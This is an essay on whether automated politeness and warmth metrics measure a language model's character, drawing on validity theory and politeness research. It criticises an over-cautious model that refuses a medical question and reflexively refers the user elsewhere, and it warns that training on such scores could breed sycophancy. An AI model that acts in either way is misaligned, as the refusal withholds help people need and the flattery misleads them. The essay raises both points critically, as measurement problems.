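# Do Automated Politeness and Warmth Scores Measure a Language Model's Character?

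## What would make a politeness or warmth score valid?

Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Model character* means the stable dispositions, such as warmth, candour and respect, that a developer wants a model to show across situations. Nobody can observe a disposition directly, so researchers often use a *style metric*, a program that scores a text for a quality of its style, such as politeness or warmth. Some style metrics count words, some are classifiers trained on human ratings, and some are language models instructed to grade. People then treat the score as information about the model that wrote the text. *Validity* concerns whether the evidence supports that interpretation. Psychologists developed the concept for tests of intelligence and personality.

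Suppose someone taking warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. It could reply, "Thank you so much for asking, and I'm so sorry about your back. I really appreciate your trust. I'm sorry that I can't advise on medicines, but please do speak to a professional." Or it could reply more bluntly, "Don't take it. Ibuprofen on top of warfarin can cause serious bleeding. Paracetamol is usually the safer painkiller, and a pharmacist can check the dose."

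*Politeness markers* are words or constructions that a program counts as signs of politeness. The thankful reply has five: one thank-you, two apologies, an "appreciate" and a "please". The blunt reply has none and opens with a bare command. A program that counts markers will score the thankful reply much higher, even though it leaves out the one fact the person needed.

### What developers say they want

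Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish documents on how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document for its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) hope for a character with "warmth and care for the humans it interacts with", along with directness and a deep commitment to honesty. They allow its tone to be more playful in casual talk and more precise in technical work, while its core identity stays the same. This is a problem for a style metric, because two replies in quite different tones can both be in character. A score that changes with tone is tracking something the developer deliberately allows to vary.

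The thankful reply would fail by Anthropic's standard. Askell and colleagues count it as a fault to refuse a reasonable request over unlikely harms or to answer medical questions badly out of excessive caution. They want Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", and they rule out even white lies. On their account, a courteous referral can also be a symptom of the wrong character. In a case close to the warfarin one, they suggest that a model that learns always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even where this does the person no good, might come to see itself as something that "cares more about covering myself" than about the person's needs.

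On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models, around five values. It wants its models to be faithful to what people intend, to keep harm to a minimum, to be honest and transparent, to respect people's agency, and to show care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. None of this concerns phrasing. An earlier version, described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, did set a default conversational style of "warm, empathetic, and helpful". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the October revision dropped most of the style rules.

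Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that OpenAI removed kindness and love of humanity along with the style guidance, and objects that "Loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire." A program that inspects wording measures roughly the right thing if kindness is a manner of speaking, but if kindness is a trait, wording is at best slight evidence of it. Mowshowitz also reads the Spec as a set of principles for action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. The two companies therefore want somewhat different things, OpenAI a pattern of conduct and Anthropic a character behind the conduct, but polite wording alone would satisfy neither.

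### Target, proxy and reliability

Warmth, as these documents use the word, is a *construct*, a quality that researchers must infer from indicators because nobody can observe it directly. The *target* is the trait they want to know about, and the *proxy* is what they measure in its place. In the warfarin case, the target is a disposition to look after the person, and the proxy is a count of markers.

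A proxy can be valid if we know how it relates to what it is meant to measure. People can read temperature from the length of a column of mercury because physicists know how mercury expands with heat. A count of politeness markers, such as thanks and apologies, needs a similar explanation of how care for a person produces them, and when it doesn't.

*Reliability* is the consistency of a measurement when one repeats it. Psychologists usually define it through classical test theory, which splits an observed score into two parts:

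$X = T + E$

Here $X$ is the score on one occasion, $E$ is random error, and $T$ is the "true score". Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from $T$, $\mathrm{Var}(T)/\mathrm{Var}(X)$, and it runs from 0 to 1. Despite its name, $T$ is only the average score that the same instrument would give over endless repetitions. It need not be the true amount of warmth, or of whatever else the instrument is named for.

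An example with invented figures shows the gap. A program counts the markers in each of five replies to the warfarin question, then counts them again. A panel of people who know the medical facts rates each reply from 0 to 10 on how well it meets the person's needs.

| Reply | Markers, first run | Markers, second run | Panel rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thankful, no answer | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Blunt, correct answer | 0 | 0 | 7 |
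| Correct answer, with "sorry about your back" | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Apologetic lecture on self-medication, no answer | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| "Ask a pharmacist before you take anything" | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The two runs agree perfectly, so the count has no random error and its reliability is 1. The correlation between the count and the panel's ratings is about −0.69, on a scale from −1 (a perfect inverse relationship) to 1 (a perfect direct relationship). In this small set, the program measures marker use without error, but anyone who used its counts to measure care would tend to rank the less caring replies higher.

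Reliability still matters because it limits how strongly a score can correlate with other measures, though high reliability does not guarantee validity. Under the usual assumptions of classical test theory, the correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A warmth score with a reliability of 0.64 can therefore correlate at most 0.8 with any outside measure, even a perfectly reliable one.

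Character is supposed to hold across situations, so a score should also be tested across topics, users and moods. A model could score steadily on a hundred friendly questions and behave quite differently once a user gets angry. Rescoring the same text is less useful. A fixed program gives the same text the same number every time, so repeating it adds no information. A *judge model*, a language model prompted to rate another model's output, may give different numbers on different runs, so repeating it shows how consistent its ratings are.

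### From a vague idea to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a four-level framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier (2001), which can help turn a trait such as warmth into a number without losing its meaning. The *background concept* is the full range of meanings people attach to a word. The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, which must connect the idea to things one can observe. The *measurement instruments* are the procedures that produce numbers, such as classifiers, guidelines for human raters and rules for combining scores. The *measurements* are the numbers themselves.

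The background concept of warmth includes a friendly tone, kindness, patience, loyalty, and a willingness to tell people unwelcome things for their own good. These qualities can conflict. Someone who associates warmth with a cheerful shop assistant and someone who associates it with a frank old friend will disagree about whether the blunt warfarin reply is warm, and computation will not settle the question.

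The second level makes somebody choose. Social psychologists offer a starting point: warmth is the perception that another has good intentions, and it covers friendliness and trustworthiness. From there one might pick four indicators for a model's reply and score each from 0 to 2:

- it meets the need that the person's message reveals;
- it acknowledges the person's circumstances;
- it avoids blame and condescension;
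- it avoids false reassurance.

The definition must also state how the indicators combine, because the rule can change how replies compare. With simple addition, the thankful reply gets 0 for meeting the need and 2 for each of the other three indicators, for a total of 6. The blunt reply also totals 6, with 2 for meeting the need, 0 for acknowledging the sore back, and 2 for each of the remaining two. If the mark for meeting the need instead multiplies the sum of the other three, the thankful reply drops to 0 and the blunt one gets 2 × 4 = 8. The right rule depends on what warmth is, specifically whether friendliness can make up for a missing warning.

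One could fairly object that meeting the need belongs under competence, which social psychologists usually rate separately from warmth. A model might leave out the warning about the interaction between the two drugs because it lacks the information, or it might have the information and omit it out of caution. Only the second omission shows something about whose interests count, but the two replies could be identical. So if warmth is about intentions, even a careful rater can miss it when scoring a single text, and a researcher would need to find out separately what the model could have answered.

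At the third level, researchers turn the definition into an instrument. Human raters could apply the four indicators, but researchers would have to choose whether to use linguists, pharmacists, people who take warfarin, or paid crowdworkers with a page of guidelines and worked examples. A judge model could rate responses using the same guidelines. A word list could replace the definition, but it would detect at most one of the four indicators, the acknowledgement, and only crudely.

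The last step is to measure the model's replies, and Wallach and colleagues insist that researchers first state the population from which they draw them. Researchers can draw conclusions about what ordinary users encounter from replies in ordinary use, and about a model's weak points from replies to hostile prompts. For an unreleased model, they have no conversation logs, and they cannot simply replay users' messages from an older model's logs, because what people wrote depended on that model's replies. Researchers often simulate users instead, but the simulations also need validating. The problem is serious for warmth, because much of it shows only in the later turns of a conversation, when the user is upset or the model has made a mistake.

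The framework's main use is to separate disputes about what warmth means from disputes about whether a program follows a given definition of it. People can then debate the definition without knowing any programming. Wallach and colleagues find that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models, which rest on high-level definitions and leave crowdworkers to rely on their own, possibly contradictory, ideas of a stereotype. A request to "rate how warm this reply is from 1 to 5" has the same problem. The frank-friend rater and the shop-assistant rater will both answer it, but the average of their answers has no clear meaning.

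### Kinds of evidence

*Construct validity* is the extent to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct it is named after. No single experiment establishes it. The table lists five of the main kinds of evidence, largely as Wallach and colleagues describe them, and gives one test of each for a warmth score.

| Kind of validity | Definition | Test for a warmth score |
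|---|---|---|
| Content | How fully the definition reflects the concept, and how closely the instrument follows the definition | Do the scored features include candour and attention to the person's needs, or only friendly phrases? |
| Convergent | Agreement with other, already validated measures of the same or a similar construct | Do high-scoring replies also get high warmth ratings from the people who received them? |
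| Discriminant | The ability to come apart from measures of different constructs | Does the score separate from scores for cheerfulness, formality and length? |
| Criterion | Success in predicting an outcome outside the construct that is known to relate to it | Do users of high-scoring models later report that the advice served their interests? |
| Consequential | The effects of measuring, and of using the numbers | Once developers choose models by the score, do users get better treatment or only more thanks? |

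"Criterion validity", the older term in psychological testing, covers both predictions of later outcomes and agreement with outcomes observed at the same time. Wallach and colleagues use the narrower term "predictive validity". They also include *face validity*, which means that a measure looks reasonable to the people who inspect it and is unrelated to "face" in politeness theory. Face validity is the weakest of these kinds of evidence. Style metrics tend to do well on it because a list that contains "thank you" and "sorry" looks like a list of polite words.

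Convergent evidence, or agreement between measures, is stronger when the measures use different methods. If two programs both count thank-yous, their agreement shows only that they share a proxy. A better test would compare a program's scores with the judgements of people who acted on the model's advice. If these disagree, the program may be faulty, or the scores and the judgements may be based on different definitions of warmth.

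Discriminant evidence is harder to interpret than the table suggests, because warmth and cheerfulness sometimes do occur together. Wallach and colleagues make the same point about text that demeans social groups, which is often hostile as well. A score for demeaning text would be suspect if it matched a hostility score very closely or not at all. One practical approach is to look at cases where warmth and cheerfulness diverge, such as a sober reply to a bereaved person or a chirpy refusal. Mathematics tests for language models have a serious problem with discriminant validity, because their results correlate with how often particular numbers occur in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with skill at reasoning. Psychologists can examine convergent and discriminant evidence together in a grid of correlations, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

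All this evidence is specific to a context, so a score that works on one kind of text and one group of readers needs fresh checks before anyone applies it to another. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that no general rule determines how much validity is enough, but they ask for more when the stakes are higher. A rough warmth score might be good enough for comparing drafts of a greeting but inadequate for deciding whether a model is fit to answer questions about warfarin.

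### Does the trait have to cause the score?

The idea of construct validity goes back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Testers had mostly checked a test against a criterion, such as success in flight school for a pilot aptitude test, but a trait such as anxiety had no accepted criterion. Cronbach and Meehl proposed embedding the trait in a theory, a "nomological network" of lawlike links between the construct, other constructs and observable behaviour, and validating the test by testing the theory's predictions. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment, so validation never quite finishes. Marker counts rarely come with such a theory, which for model warmth might predict that a warm model volunteers warnings, and that it does so for rude users as well as polite ones.

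In the 1980s, Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, broadened the concept of validity to one overall judgement about the inferences and actions that people base on scores. Two of his terms describe problems with marker counts. *Construct underrepresentation* means that a measure leaves out part of the trait, as a marker count leaves out the warning about bleeding. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that scores vary for reasons unrelated to the trait, as when a longer reply contains more markers. Messick also argued that validity includes the consequences of testing, and Wallach and colleagues credit him with that proposal.

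Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected most of this in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. On their view, correlations with other measures may be evidence of validity, but they don't define it. The consequences of using a test don't affect its validity either, just as a thermometer still measures temperature when somebody misuses the reading.

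Messick's side can reply that consequences matter particularly for language models, because a developer can train a model on its warmth score. The model may then produce more markers of warmth without any more care, and a link between score and trait that held before the training may fail after it. Johnson (2026) sums up the worry in *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis on the evaluation of generative AI: "What we measure, we amplify." Even someone who accepts Borsboom's definition has to watch the consequences, because they can change what causes the score.

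Borsboom's causal condition is more demanding, and it seems the right one to apply to claims about character. It could be tested by making a model more disposed to look after people, leaving its instructions about wording unchanged, and seeing whether the score rises. A count of politeness markers might well fall if the more caring model cut apologies to make room for a warning. The condition that the attribute exists is also hard to establish. In people, a friendly tone and real concern often occur together, so we use one word for both. Whether a language model has any single property that produces both is an open empirical question. If training can raise one without the other, a single "warmth" score may not correspond to any property of the model.

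A developer could avoid the causal question by defining warmth as a certain pattern of conduct rather than as the cause of that conduct. Wallach and colleagues allow both kinds of definition. The task would then be to count the conduct properly. This is a respectable choice, and it fits OpenAI's principles of action better than Anthropic's talk of character. However, a tally of conduct supports conclusions only about the kinds of situation in the sample. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* expresses the hope that models will show good judgement in situations their instructions do not address, and those are the situations a sample is most likely to lack.

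## What does politeness theory mean by positive and negative face?

To judge what a count of thanks and apologies measures, we need to explain why people thank and apologise. Most researchers start from *face*, the public self-image that a person claims in an interaction, as in "saving face" or "losing face".

### Goffman's idea of face

The sociologist Erving Goffman wrote in *Interaction Ritual* (1967) that everyone in an encounter takes a *line*, a pattern of words and behaviour that shows how they see the situation and everyone in it, including themselves. Face is the positive social value that a person claims through that line. A surgeon who talks calmly about tomorrow's operation claims to be competent, and she keeps that face as long as her colleagues and events support the claim. If she then gets the patient's name wrong, she will probably feel embarrassed, and so may everyone else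 in the room. Goffman therefore located face in the flow of events rather than in the person, and described it as on loan from society.

*Face-work* is whatever people do to keep events consistent with face, their own or anyone else's. For example, they change the subject, ignore a rumbling stomach, or mention early on that they will have to leave before the end. When something goes wrong, the repair typically takes four moves. Somebody points out the offence, the offender offers an apology or an excuse, the offended person accepts it, and the offender shows gratitude. The apology works partly because the offender, by criticising himself, shows that he will accept a penalty for having hurt someone. A language model probably suffers no such penalty, so its apologies are weaker evidence of concern than a person's, even when the words are identical.

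Goffman was cautious about inferring motives from courtesy. He compared studying face-saving to studying traffic rules, from which we learn how people get past one another but not where they are going or why they obey. Someone may protect your face because they feel affection for you, believe you have a right to it, want to avoid your anger, or want to keep up their own image as a considerate person. He also noticed that face-work can harm the person it protects. A tactful speaker may word a reply so ambiguously that "the others' face is preserved even if their welfare is not", which fairly describes the thankful reply to the warfarin question.

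### Two kinds of face, and what threatens them

In *Politeness*, the linguists Brown and Levinson (1987) used the idea of face to explain how people choose their words. They studied Tamil in south India, Tzeltal in Mexico, and British and American English, and argued that the same principles underlie polite speech everywhere. Their main change to Goffman's idea was to treat face as two sets of wants. *Positive face* is the wish to be liked, approved of and included. *Negative face* is the wish to act freely and not be imposed on. "Negative" here means free from interference, not bad.

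A *face-threatening act* is an utterance that conflicts with someone's face wants. Requests, advice and warnings threaten the hearer's negative face because they put pressure on what the hearer does next. Criticism and disagreement threaten the hearer's positive face. Even a compliment can threaten negative face, because it shows that the speaker is interested in something that belongs to the hearer. Speakers also threaten their own face when they thank someone, which acknowledges a debt, or apologise, which admits a fault. On this view, much of what people want from an assistant (advice, corrections, warnings, the occasional refusal) is face-threatening.

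Speakers have five options when an act threatens face. They can leave the act out, or do it *off record*, ambiguously enough that nobody can hold them to it. They can also do it *on record*, making their intention clear. The University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009) explains that speakers who go on record can speak baldly or add *redress*, wording that gives face to counteract the damage. Redress can be *positive politeness* or *negative politeness*, depending on which face it addresses.

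Suppose a user asks an assistant to tidy a paragraph that says a price is back where it started after rising by 20% and then falling by 20%. The price is actually 4% lower, because the fall applies to the higher figure (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96). Here is the correction worded using each strategy.

| Strategy | Reply |
|---|---|
| Bald on record | "That's wrong. The price ends up 4% lower." |
| Positive politeness | "You've explained this really clearly, and we're nearly there. Let's fix the last figure, which catches everyone out: the price ends up 4% lower." |
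| Negative politeness | "I'm sorry to interrupt, but could you possibly check the last figure? It seems the price might end up about 4% lower." |
| Off record | "Percentages are funny things once the starting point moves." |
| Silence | "Here's your paragraph, tidied up. Thank you for sharing it, and please tell me if you need anything else!" |

The second reply offers praise, a shared "we" and reassurance that everyone makes this mistake. The third apologises, asks instead of telling, and hedges. The fourth leaves the user to work out that anything is wrong. A person who decides against raising a mistake can say nothing, but an assistant still has to reply, so it usually leaves the mistake out of an otherwise courteous message. A program that counts only thanks, apologies and "please" gives the fourth reply 2, the highest score in the table, just as it favoured the thankful reply about warfarin.

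Off-record wording can also protect the speaker. Pinker argues in *The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts* that Brown and Levinson assumed too much cooperation, because two people in a conversation may have conflicting goals. A hint about percentages lets the speaker deny having criticised anybody.

Bald speech, which has no politeness markers, is often acceptable. Brown and Levinson expected it where speed matters or where the act is clearly in the hearer's interest, as when somebody shouts "Your headlights are on!" across a car park. Another example is saying "Don't take it" to a person on warfarin who is about to take ibuprofen. The lack of politeness markers in that reply doesn't signal disrespect, and apologising first would only have delayed the warning.

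### How much politeness does an act need?

Brown and Levinson proposed that speakers estimate the weight of a face-threatening act by adding three quantities:

$W = D + P + R$

$D$ is the social distance between speaker and hearer, $P$ is the hearer's power over the speaker, and $R$ is how serious an imposition or affront the act is in their culture. As $W$ rises, speakers should choose strategies further down the table, from bald speech towards silence.

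The same correction can carry different weights in two settings, as these invented values from 1 to 5 show. In the first, a student has been working through practice exercises with the assistant for an hour and has asked it to catch mistakes. They are familiar with each other ($D = 1$), the student has little authority over the assistant ($P = 1$), and a slip in an exercise is trivial ($R = 1$), so $W = 3$ and the bald correction is enough. In the second, a finance director is using her company's new assistant for the first time, and the mistake is in a report she has approved for the board. Here $D = 4$, $P = 5$ and $R = 4$, so $W = 13$ out of 15. Brown and Levinson set no cut-off points, but we would expect careful negative politeness, a hint, or no correction at all at that weight.

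This seems right as a prediction about a nervous junior employee, but it would be terrible advice for an assistant, because the director needs the right figure far more than the student does. People can feel the most pressure to soften a correction when it matters most. Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu found something similar when they asked airline captains and first officers how they would tell each other to change course around a thunderstorm. The captains mostly gave commands, and the first officers mostly hinted. Airlines have since trained crews to speak more directly.

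Adding the three values assumes that one point of distance matters as much as one point of power, though neither has a unit. It also treats different relationships as equivalent. A stranger with no authority ($D = 5$, $P = 1$) and a boss who is an old friend ($D = 1$, $P = 5$) give the same total for the same correction, yet most people would joke with the friend and apologise to the stranger. The formula is therefore more useful as a list of factors to consider than as a calculation.

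Even treated only as a list, the three quantities are a problem for style metrics because none of them is a property of the reply. A program that scores only the reply can detect the redress but not the weight that would call for it, so it cannot tell whether the amount is right. Access to the user's messages would help in some cases (the student did ask for corrections), but it might not reveal that the other user is a director or that the board is about to read her report. A model that hedged every sentence for every user would score well on a count of hedges without adjusting to anyone.

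### When closeness and distance conflict

Brown and Levinson's definition of politeness covers both friendliness and formality. Speakers use positive politeness to claim closeness and negative politeness to keep a distance, so more of one can undo the other. Saying "We're nearly there" to the finance director presumes a partnership she hasn't agreed to. Saying "I'm sorry to interrupt, but could you possibly..." to the student after an hour of easy conversation might sound as if the assistant had taken offence.

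*Managing rapport in talk* (Spencer-Oatey, 2002) includes a case that shows how considerate distance can be hurtful. A Chinese professor spent a month collecting data at a British university. The head of department gave him no duties so that he would be free for his research. At the end, the head said that everyone had enjoyed the visit and that he hoped they would keep in touch. The professor answered courteously, so a transcript of their farewell would look polite on both sides. But the professor was disappointed that nobody had invited him to lecture. He wondered whether the department looked down on his work, and he decided not to keep up the contact.

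Something like this could easily happen when a user tells an assistant that her father has died and asks for help with a letter to his bank. One reply tells her that she must be heartbroken and that she isn't alone. Another offers a single line of condolence and a good draft. The first might comfort her, or it might feel intrusive coming from a machine she asked for a letter. The second might be a relief or seem cold. A program that adds markers of both kinds of politeness into one score doesn't choose between them, and it gives its highest score to a reply that both gushes and hedges. Separate scores would at least show which kind of politeness a model uses more, but not which kind this user wanted.

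### Maxims instead of face

The linguist Geoffrey Leech explained politeness by rules of conversation. Haugh and Kádár (2013), in *Understandings of Politeness*, set out his six maxims:

- tact: minimise cost to others and maximise their benefit;
- generosity: minimise benefit to oneself and maximise one's own cost;
- approbation: praise others rather than criticise them;
- modesty: play down praise of oneself;
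- agreement: minimise disagreement;
- sympathy: minimise antipathy.

"Make the sandwiches" is less polite than "Have another sandwich" because it asks the hearer to work, while the second offers the hearer something. Both are bare imperatives without a "please", so a program would have to identify who benefits in order to rank them. It might be able to tell from the words in this case, but "Take the early train" could be for the speaker's convenience or the hearer's.

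Leech later combined the maxims into one Grand Strategy of Politeness. To be polite, a speaker expresses meanings that place a high value on the other person's wants, qualities, opinions and feelings, and a low value on the speaker's own. This covers congratulations and condolences more naturally than face threat does, since someone who says "I'm sorry to hear about your father" often has nothing to repair. Leech (2007), in *Politeness*, reports the charge that Brown and Levinson overemphasised threat and assumed individualistic, egalitarian motives typical of the West. Part of that dispute concerns Japanese honorifics, which Ide argues follow a "discernment" of social norms rather than a strategy, and Hwang's separation of deference from politeness in Korean. Hong (2009) discusses both in *Beyond Politeness*.

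The strategy gives mixed guidance on the pricing mistake. Valuing the user's opinion favours agreeing that the price is back where it started, while valuing what the user wants, presumably a correct paragraph, favours correcting the mistake. Leech could answer that he was describing how people make themselves sound polite, and that other considerations can override the strategy. Indeed, Leech and Larina (2014), in *Politeness*, mostly avoid the word "maxim" because it suggests a moral imperative. Leech's answer would be fair, but a developer who turned the strategy into a score and trained a model on it would still be treating it as an imperative. The score would reward praise and agreement, which could encourage *sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests.

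Defenders of face can also ask why people follow these maxims. Spencer-Oatey suggests that the two approaches are complementary, with maxims as constraints that help people manage one another's competing wants. Combining the approaches seems more useful than choosing between them. A program would then need to identify both what a reply expresses and whose wants it serves.

### Is politeness in the words or in the hearer?

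Gino Eelen and Richard Watts raised an objection that is more damaging for text-based scores. They held that politeness is an evaluation people make, not a property of sentences. Many theorists now agree. Mills (2015), in *Politeness*, describes it as a judgement others make about someone's behaviour, often about whether it suits the community. In *Politeness and impoliteness*, a review of forty years of research, Brown (2017) likewise describes a shift in focus from linguistic forms towards how people negotiate politeness in context.

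Locher and Watts (2005), in *Politeness theory and relational work*, use requests for a pen to argue that no expression is inherently polite. "Could you lend me your pen?" looks more polite than "Lend me your pen", but a married couple might use either and notice no difference. "Oi! Pen!" sounds rude until one learns that the speakers are friends who talk like that. A request that opens "I wonder whether you would be so very kind" would strike many people as sarcastic.

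Locher and Watts also think that most considerate behaviour is merely appropriate, or *politic*, and goes unnoticed. People notice when someone does more or less than the situation calls for, and Locher and Watts expect them to react to over-politeness roughly as they react to rudeness. If this hypothesis is right, a score should not rise with every extra politeness marker. The fifth apology in a reply should lower the score, and the point at which apologies become excessive will differ between the student and the finance director.

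People in the same conversation can also judge a remark differently. Haugh and Kádár analyse the opening of the film *The Social Network*, in which Mark tells his girlfriend Erica that if he gets into an exclusive club, she will meet people she wouldn't normally meet. He thinks he is stating a fact. She takes him to mean that she is beneath those people, and breaks up with him. She then suggests that they be friends, and has to explain that she was only being polite. Both are American students of similar background, so cultural difference hardly explains the misunderstandings. Haugh and Kádár therefore distinguish participants' judgements from those of observers, who have nothing at stake. A program that scores a chat transcript models an observer at best, and a paid rater who reads someone else's conversation is also an observer.

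Locher and Watts distrust asking people how polite a remark was, because the question may impose a scale that nobody had in mind at the time. Instead they interpret conversations they took part in themselves, so they know the setting well, but their readings are hard for anyone else to check.

The older theory is still useful despite their argument. Grainger (2018), in *We're not in a club now*, analyses a courtroom exchange using ideas such as face threat and positive and negative politeness, and argues that they provide a vocabulary for describing interaction as it unfolds. Locher and Watts themselves keep Brown and Levinson's strategies as possible ways of managing a relationship. Even if no phrase is inherently polite, a phrase can still be evidence of politeness or rudeness. "Oi! Pen!" is friendly only between certain people, so a program that knows nothing about the speakers could reasonably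 guess that it is rude. The program would be predicting how a particular group of readers would judge the words in a typical setting. That is worth knowing, as long as nobody mistakes it for the judgement of the person who received the reply.

### Rights as well as face

People sometimes resent treatment that doesn't threaten their face. Spencer-Oatey asked 14 Chinese students in Britain, most of them recent arrivals, to record incidents that noticeably affected how they felt about another person. Of the 59 incidents she analysed, 41 were negative, 17 were positive and one was mixed. Some students described humiliation, as the theory of face would predict, but others described unfairness, exclusion or wasted time. She therefore separated face from *sociality rights*, the entitlements people claim in their dealings with others, and divided each into two kinds.

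| Concern | What people want | In the correction example |
|---|---|---|
| Quality face | A good opinion of their abilities and other personal qualities | The user wants to seem numerate |
| Social identity face | Recognition of their role or standing | The director wants to be treated as a director |
| Equity rights | Fair treatment, without exploitation or undue imposition | The user is owed a warning about the mistake |
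| Association rights | Involvement that suits the relationship | The student expects the friendly tone to continue |

One of her students asked an employment agent every day whether there would be a night shift. Each time he said "tomorrow" and assured her he was sure. Finally he lost patience and told her there was no work. His bluntness offended her, but her written complaint was that he could have told her directly and had wasted her time. Counting politeness markers would reveal little wrong with his earlier assurances, even though they caused most of the harm.

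Spencer-Oatey presents the study as exploratory, and a sample of fourteen students at one university cannot show how common each concern is. She also concedes that researchers have no good way to measure how sensitive someone is to face, which makes it hard to establish that face and rights are distinct. Culpeper, Marti and colleagues later applied her categories to 500 impolite events that students reported in England, China, Finland, Germany and Turkey, and found that the framework generally accounted well for them.

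Rights are even harder to identify from a text than face, because they depend on what one person owes another. The hint about percentages spares the finance director's face but leaves her to present an incorrect figure to the board. To detect that this wrongs her, a program would need information showing that the figure is incorrect, that the assistant could have told her so, and that she was relying on the assistant to do so.

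## How do formality, deference and register differ from respect?

The hint to the finance director was polite but not respectful, if *respect* means treating a person as someone whose judgement, interests and freedom count. Three features of language often accompany respect, and people easily mistake them for it. *Formality* is the degree to which wording is careful, impersonal and suited to official or distant settings. *Deference* expresses another person's higher standing, as when a barrister says "Your Honour". A *register* is a variety of language tied to a kind of situation, such as legal prose or chat between friends.

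A program can detect formality, deference and register fairly directly because they are largely a matter of wording. Respect isn't, but a score for formal or deferential wording might still be a usable proxy if that wording reliably accompanied respect.

### One sentence, changed four ways

Suppose a council has rejected a woman's claim for help with her rent, and she asks an assistant whether the decision is final. She has until Friday to appeal. The table starts with a plain answer and changes one quality at a time, keeping the others as constant as English allows.

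| What changes | Reply |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "You can still appeal, but you need to send the form by Friday." |
| More formality | "An appeal remains possible, but the form must be submitted by Friday." |
| More deference | "You can still appeal, ma'am, but you need to send the form by Friday." |
| Another register | "Appeal: open. Form due: Friday." |
| Less respect | "You can still appeal, but you don't need the hassle, so I'd leave it." |

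The formal reply drops "you" and no longer mentions who has to submit the form, so it sounds like an official letter. It gives the same facts, and she can act on either version. "Ma'am" acknowledges a higher standing but gives her no more help. It also makes the sentence slightly more formal. Deference is hard to separate from formality in English, although "You can still appeal, boss" would show deference (perhaps jokingly) without formality.

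Register is the hardest of the four to isolate because each register has its own usual level of formality. The reply in note form would look normal in a to-do list and curt in a conversation. A contract and a scientific paper are about equally formal but belong to different registers. Readers also expect different things from each register, so "Chop the onions" isn't rude in a recipe. These differences can distort comparisons between models. If people mostly ask one model for computer code and another for letters to customers, the second will score higher on a marker count, even if both treat their users equally well.

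The last reply is as casual and friendly as the first. But the assistant has decided for her that the appeal isn't worth the trouble, and it has left out the deadline she would need if she disagreed. If she had asked for an opinion, and the assistant knew that appeals like hers almost always fail, "I'd leave it" could be respectful advice, provided it came with the reason and the deadline. All five replies score zero on a count of "please", thanks and apologies.

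### Can deference come apart from politeness?

English has few fixed forms of deference apart from titles. Korean and Japanese build deference into their grammar through *honorifics*, which mark the standing of the listener or the person being discussed. The linguist Hwang (1990) used two Korean sentences to argue that deference and politeness are independent. Kim and Brown (2024) reproduce the sentences with translations in *What Do Korean Speakers Know About Politeness?*

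Hwang used two Korean sentences to distinguish deference from politeness. The first, "Father, put this away," is a bare command, although its verb has two honorific endings, one for the father as the person who will act and one for him as the listener. Hwang called it "deferential but impolite". The second, "In-soo, will you put this away for me?", has no honorifics, but it is worded as a suggestion and presents the act as a favour. Hwang called it "non-deferential but polite". A rough English equivalent would be "Move your car, Your Honour" beside "Dave, could you move your car for me?" Hwang thought that politeness comes from the speaker's psychology, whereas society imposes deference as a code.

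Sachiko Ide drew a related distinction in Japanese between *discernment* and *volition*. Discernment, a translation of *wakimae*, means following social convention by choosing the form that fits the ranks and roles of the people involved. Volition is the deliberate use of a strategy such as joking or seeking agreement, and Ide thought Brown and Levinson had written mainly about this.

Pizziconi's *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language* gives an example from Yoshiko Matsumoto, who criticised Brown and Levinson on similar grounds. A Japanese speaker can say "Today is Saturday" in at least three ways, including *kyoo wa doyoobi da*, *kyoo wa doyoobi desu* and *kyoo wa doyoobi degozaimasu*. All three give the same information, which threatens nobody's face, but the speaker still has to choose a form of "is" that suits the relationship with the listener.

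Using a form that convention requires shows little more than that the speaker knows the convention. A barrister says "Your Honour" even to a judge she despises. Leaving out a required form is much better evidence of the speaker's attitude, because it risks causing offence. A program that awarded points for honorifics would therefore mostly measure who was speaking to whom. Because English has so few of these forms, the program's scores would also lack *measurement invariance*, the property that equal scores mean equal amounts of what is being measured in different groups or languages.

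Pizziconi accepts that convention matters more than Brown and Levinson allowed, but she thinks Ide and Matsumoto overstated the contrast. Ide herself had described in 1982 how speakers choose to avoid honorifics for effect, or to use them to signal a temporary distance or protect themselves from others. Pizziconi regrets that Ide's later work replaced these observations with a more rigid opposition between discernment and volition. If she is right, a listener may learn a good deal about a speaker's attitude from an unexpected honorific, but only if the listener knows what the speaker normally uses.

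Kim and Brown raise a more basic objection to Hwang's pair, pointing out that only linguists' invented examples show Koreans separating politeness from the use of honorifics. Choi (2018), in *Politeness by Manifestation of Deference*, argues that the separation is "not tenable". According to A. H.-O. Kim's *Politeness in Korea* (2011), Korean speakers translate the English word "politeness" with words that mean being deferential, and they consider it rude not to use honorifics to a superior. On that account, the sentence to In-soo is polite only because In-soo is not the speaker's superior, and the same wording would probably offend a father.

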